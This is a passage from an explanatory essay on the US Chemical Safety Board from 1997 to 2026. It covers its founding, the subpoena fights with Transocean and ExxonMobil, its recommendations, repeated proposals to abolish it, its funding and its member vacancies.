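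On November 1, eleven days after the report came out, the White House's *President Clinton Uses Line-Item Veto Authority* (1997) announced seven cancellations in the bill, worth $14 million. Three cut EPA projects, but the board kept its funding.

The White House did not explain in the announcement why it had spared the board. Change to Win, where Frumin later worked, attributes the decision to public attention to the weakness of the joint investigation. Frumin was part of the campaign and had reason to think it had worked, but the timing supports this explanation. The administration had treated the Napp report as a test of its alternative to the board, and the report had given the board's supporters new arguments less than two weeks before the decision.

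### Opening, and the first investigation

The board opened on January 5, 1998, with four people, two of them board members, in four small offices. Its first budget was a third of what the Senate committee had proposed in 1989, not adjusted for inflation. It was less than a sixth of the NTSB's 1989 budget, when the NTSB had about 350 staff. According to GAO, the board planned to hire up to 15 people, and by February 1999 it had 20 employees and four members.

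The industry's reaction was mild. Oil & Gas Journal reported that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, called the board "a better option" for timely and independent analysis of accidents but wanted it to hire people with the right expertise. The refiners' association was neutral, and its spokesman asked, "In theory, how could you oppose it?"

Two days after the board opened, an explosion at Sierra Chemical's explosives plant in Nevada killed four men, and the board began its first investigation the next day. Nevada later wrote into law the board's recommendations on bilingual safety training, more frequent inspections of explosives plants, and paying workers by the piece.

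## How the powers and the independence have held up, 1998 to 2026

On April 20, 2010, gas surged up a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing eleven people. The CSB was one of many federal agencies that investigated. It served five subpoenas on Transocean, the company operating the rig, to obtain answers to written questions and records, including those of Transocean's internal inquiry. Transocean did not fully comply, because it thought the board had no authority over an accident at sea.

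Judges rarely refuse to enforce an agency's subpoena, but they will if the agency lacks jurisdiction, so Transocean based its entire appeal on jurisdiction. The board can investigate only releases from a "stationary source", and Transocean argued that a floating rig with its own propulsion, which maritime law treats as a vessel, cannot be one.

Judge Reavley, writing for a 2–1 Fifth Circuit majority, replied that the Clean Air Act has its own definition of "stationary source", which includes "substance emitting stationary activities". The rig's eight thrusters held it over the well, where it had been for about two months, and 5,000 feet of pipe connected it to the wellhead. The majority treated the whole installation, from the rig to the seabed, as the source.

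Judge Jones, dissenting, thought this made the word "stationary" meaningless. Jones wrote that a rig on thrusters is treading water, and that nobody would call a hovering helicopter a stationary source. Jones also objected that the board's jurisdiction would now depend on what a vessel was doing at the time. That seems right, since a rig that exploded on its way to a well would probably fall outside it. But Congress had already divided jurisdiction between the board and the NTSB according to whether a release is related to transport.

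Transocean's other argument depended on a comma. Subparagraph (E) bars the board from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate". Under the usual rules of grammar, the comma makes the "which" clause a side remark, so the board cannot investigate any marine oil spill. The majority conceded that it might have agreed if it had read the sentence in isolation. But the preceding sentence twice uses "which" where careful writers would use "that", and the majority concluded that the drafters had done so again. On that reading, the board is barred only from investigating spills that the NTSB may investigate. The NTSB had no authority over this spill because the rig was drilling, not transporting anyone or anything.

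The majority also agreed with the trial judge that the board was investigating the gas release and the explosion, not the oil spill that followed. This is probably its best reason, because it doesn't depend on where the comma is placed.

The board won its subpoena case against Transocean, but the final ruling did not come until September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. The board had issued the subpoenas in 2010 and 2011, and the trial judge ordered Transocean to comply in March 2013 (Moure-Eraso, 2014, *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*). Transocean asked for the order to be suspended during its appeal, but the Fifth Circuit refused that July (*United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Inc*, 2013).

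### How far beyond the accident a subpoena can reach

An explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, on February 18, 2015, injured four workers and threw a 40-ton piece of debris about 100 feet into the unit next door. The debris landed within five feet of a tank of modified hydrofluoric acid, which is highly corrosive and toxic, but no acid escaped. ExxonMobil accepted that the board could investigate the explosion but objected to questions about the near miss with the tank.

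The board issued seven subpoenas containing 380 requests. ExxonMobil produced 65 witnesses and nearly 137,000 pages of documents but refused 56 of the requests. A district judge enforced 29 of those in full and one in part. The board's appeal covered only five requests, all about the acid or the unit that held it. For example, the board wanted 15 years of risk assessments for the unit and any studies of how well the modified acid suppressed vapor compared with the ordinary kind.

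ExxonMobil argued that these requests concerned a possible future accident, since the acid had played no part in this one. The law tells the board to investigate the "facts, conditions, and circumstances" of a release as well as its cause. In *United States v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because it would have limited the circumstances to those that helped cause the release, making the extra words redundant. Tanks of toxic acid near where the debris landed were among the circumstances of the explosion. The judges added that the board should look at the effects of a release and the harm a similar one could do. One of the judges was Lee Rosenthal, visiting from Texas, who had ordered Transocean to comply six years earlier.

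The ruling suits the Senate committee's "all cause" approach, because investigators can often learn as much about a plant from a near miss as from the damage. But the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that the board's subpoena power under subparagraph (L) does not extend to its studies of potential releases under (F). The board can therefore demand records about an acid tank that an explosion nearly hit, but it cannot use (L) to demand such records from a refinery that has the same kind of tank but has had no accident. The judges did not discuss subparagraph (M), which lets the board use EPA's powers to gather information, so the board may still have a way to compel answers for a hazard study.

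The decision came in December 2019, too late to help the Torrance investigation. The board had published its report on the explosion in May 2017. A company is unlikely to defeat the board's subpoenas in court, but it can delay complying until the investigation is over. ExxonMobil did comply with 324 of the 380 requests without a court order.

### Recommendations, and a rule 29 years late

The litigation bar does not cover criminal cases, so prosecutors can bring one while the board is investigating. Yenkin-Majestic, a paint and resin manufacturer, pleaded guilty over a 2021 explosion at its plant in Columbus, Ohio, which the board also investigated. The company has not answered the board's recommendations, and the law does not require it to. A company under criminal investigation may also think it unwise to agree in writing that its plant needed changes.

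Most of the evidence on recommendations is more favorable. The board has issued more than 1,000, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, told the paper that many of the industry's safety improvements came from the board's recommendations. But in this total, a new alarm at one plant counts the same as a new national rule.

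The Senate committee had cared most about national rules, but the board's best-known recommendation for one has so far failed. In 2002 the board reviewed 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals since 1980, which had killed 108 people. More than half involved substances that the federal process-safety rules did not cover. The board recommended that OSHA extend its rule to reactive hazards, a question OSHA had raised after the Napp explosion in 1995. OSHA asked for public comments on the change in 2013, after a fertilizer explosion in West, Texas. The committee had counted on regulators to act if they had to explain themselves in public, but 24 years after the recommendation, OSHA has not extended the rule.

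The board was also slow to write the reporting rule that the 1990 law required. Advocacy groups sued it over the delay in 2017, and it issued the rule only in 2020. Lack of money explains the first seven years of the delay but not the other 22. The committee had expected EPA to neglect optional rules. The board's neglect of a compulsory rule is a point in favor of the statutory deadlines that the committee had decided against.

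### Six requests to abolish the board

President Trump has proposed eliminating the board in every budget he has sent to Congress. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports five such requests, starting in 2017, and the fiscal 2027 budget contains a sixth. Congress did not agree to the first five and is still working on the sixth.

The first Trump administration left several of the board's leadership posts empty, and for much of 2020 and 2021 the board had a single member. It had 14 unfinished investigations when President Biden took office in January 2021, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump administration tries to slash funding for chemical disaster oversight*.

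The administration requested no money for the board for fiscal 2026. AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025) reported that the administration also expected the board to begin shutting down during fiscal 2025, a year Congress had already funded, and to be gone by October 2026. The White House cited "fiscal responsibility" and a redefinition of the federal government's proper role. It has also said that the board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA, as the Clinton administration argued in the 1990s.

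EPA, OSHA and the board respond to the same accidents, but their work can overlap very little. In March 2019, for example, a fire at a petroleum storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas, burned or released more than 70 million gallons of petroleum products over three days. EPA tested the air and water to plan the cleanup and assess fines, according to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations*. OSHA found that no workers had been hurt and saw no reason to investigate further. That left the board to find out why the terminal had caught fire. Either regulator could in theory hire people to do this, but then the agency that wrote the rules would again be judging whether they were good enough.

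Closing the board would also save very little. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million.

The chemical industry opposes abolishing the board and has a practical reason to, since the board's reports let companies learn from competitors' explosions. Some Republicans also support the board, including Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, where it has opened eight investigations since 2008. One was into a 2008 explosion that killed two workers in Institute, where the 1985 release had helped bring about the first federal planning law.

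For fiscal 2026, the House proposed $8.2 million for the board and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million. The money was part of a large spending package. Safety+Health reported that the package passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

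The administration then requested $0 for the board again, this time to "streamline functions across government". Congress receives the board's budget requests directly so that it can compare them with the president's. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* has two short paragraphs, and its only figure is the president's $0, so Congress cannot make that comparison.

The House and Senate again disagree over the board's funding. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give the board $8 million, a cut of $6 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill on November 12. A temporary funding law keeps the government open only until December 11. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the most likely outcome was another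 temporary measure, lasting into February or March. Such measures usually continue existing funding, which for the board would mean a rate of about $14 million a year.

### Two members left

In January 2026 the board had two of its five members, according to Safety+Health, and both of their terms end in February 2027. The law does not let them stay on until successors arrive. Unless the president nominates replacements and the Senate confirms them, the board could have investigators and an appropriation in March 2027 but nobody to approve a report.

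The law's protection against dismissal has become weaker, though a president who can leave seats empty has less need to fire anyone. Since *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020, the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents over the removal of officials whom Congress tried to protect. In May 2025 it allowed Trump to keep dismissed members of two multi-member bodies, the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, out of office while they challenged their removal. That month Trump also dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, although the law lists almost the same grounds for removing NTSB members as for removing CSB members.

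The CSB's members could argue that their case is different because the board cannot punish anyone and hardly regulates. The government could reply that the board issues subpoenas and has written a binding reporting rule. The members' argument has merit, but they would be rash to rely on it.

The budget requests and vacancies have not noticeably discouraged the board from speaking out. In 2026 the administration moved to roll back EPA's Risk Management Program, the accident-prevention rules that grew out of the 1990 law. The board, which the White House was trying to close, warned publicly that the rollback would be "a significant step backwards", Maui News reported. The Senate committee had wanted a board that could criticize EPA in this way.

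The board has also kept opening investigations. Its investigators arrived quickly after a chemical leak killed two workers at the Ames Goldsmith plant in West Virginia in April 2026. On May 26, a storage tank ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, releasing a wave of toxic liquid and fumes that killed 11 workers. The tank could hold 900,000 gallons and was 90 percent full, according to *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026).

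One of the dead was Norman Barlow, a 58-year-old electrical engineer who had worked at the mill for three months. His daughter said he had been trying to leave because of safety concerns and the way the mill was run. Her account does not show why the tank failed, but the board's investigators routinely look into management, as well as fatigue and deferred maintenance. An inspector looking for violations could easily overlook a complaint about how a mill is run. In 2010, a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia. The board's investigators traced the release to deferred maintenance, poor planning and poor communication between operators.

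Washington is one of the states that run their own workplace safety programs, so federal OSHA does not have the main role at Longview. The board's right to enter a plant after a fatal release, by contrast, is the same in every state. But its larger investigations often take more than a year, and the two members' terms end nine months after the tank failed.
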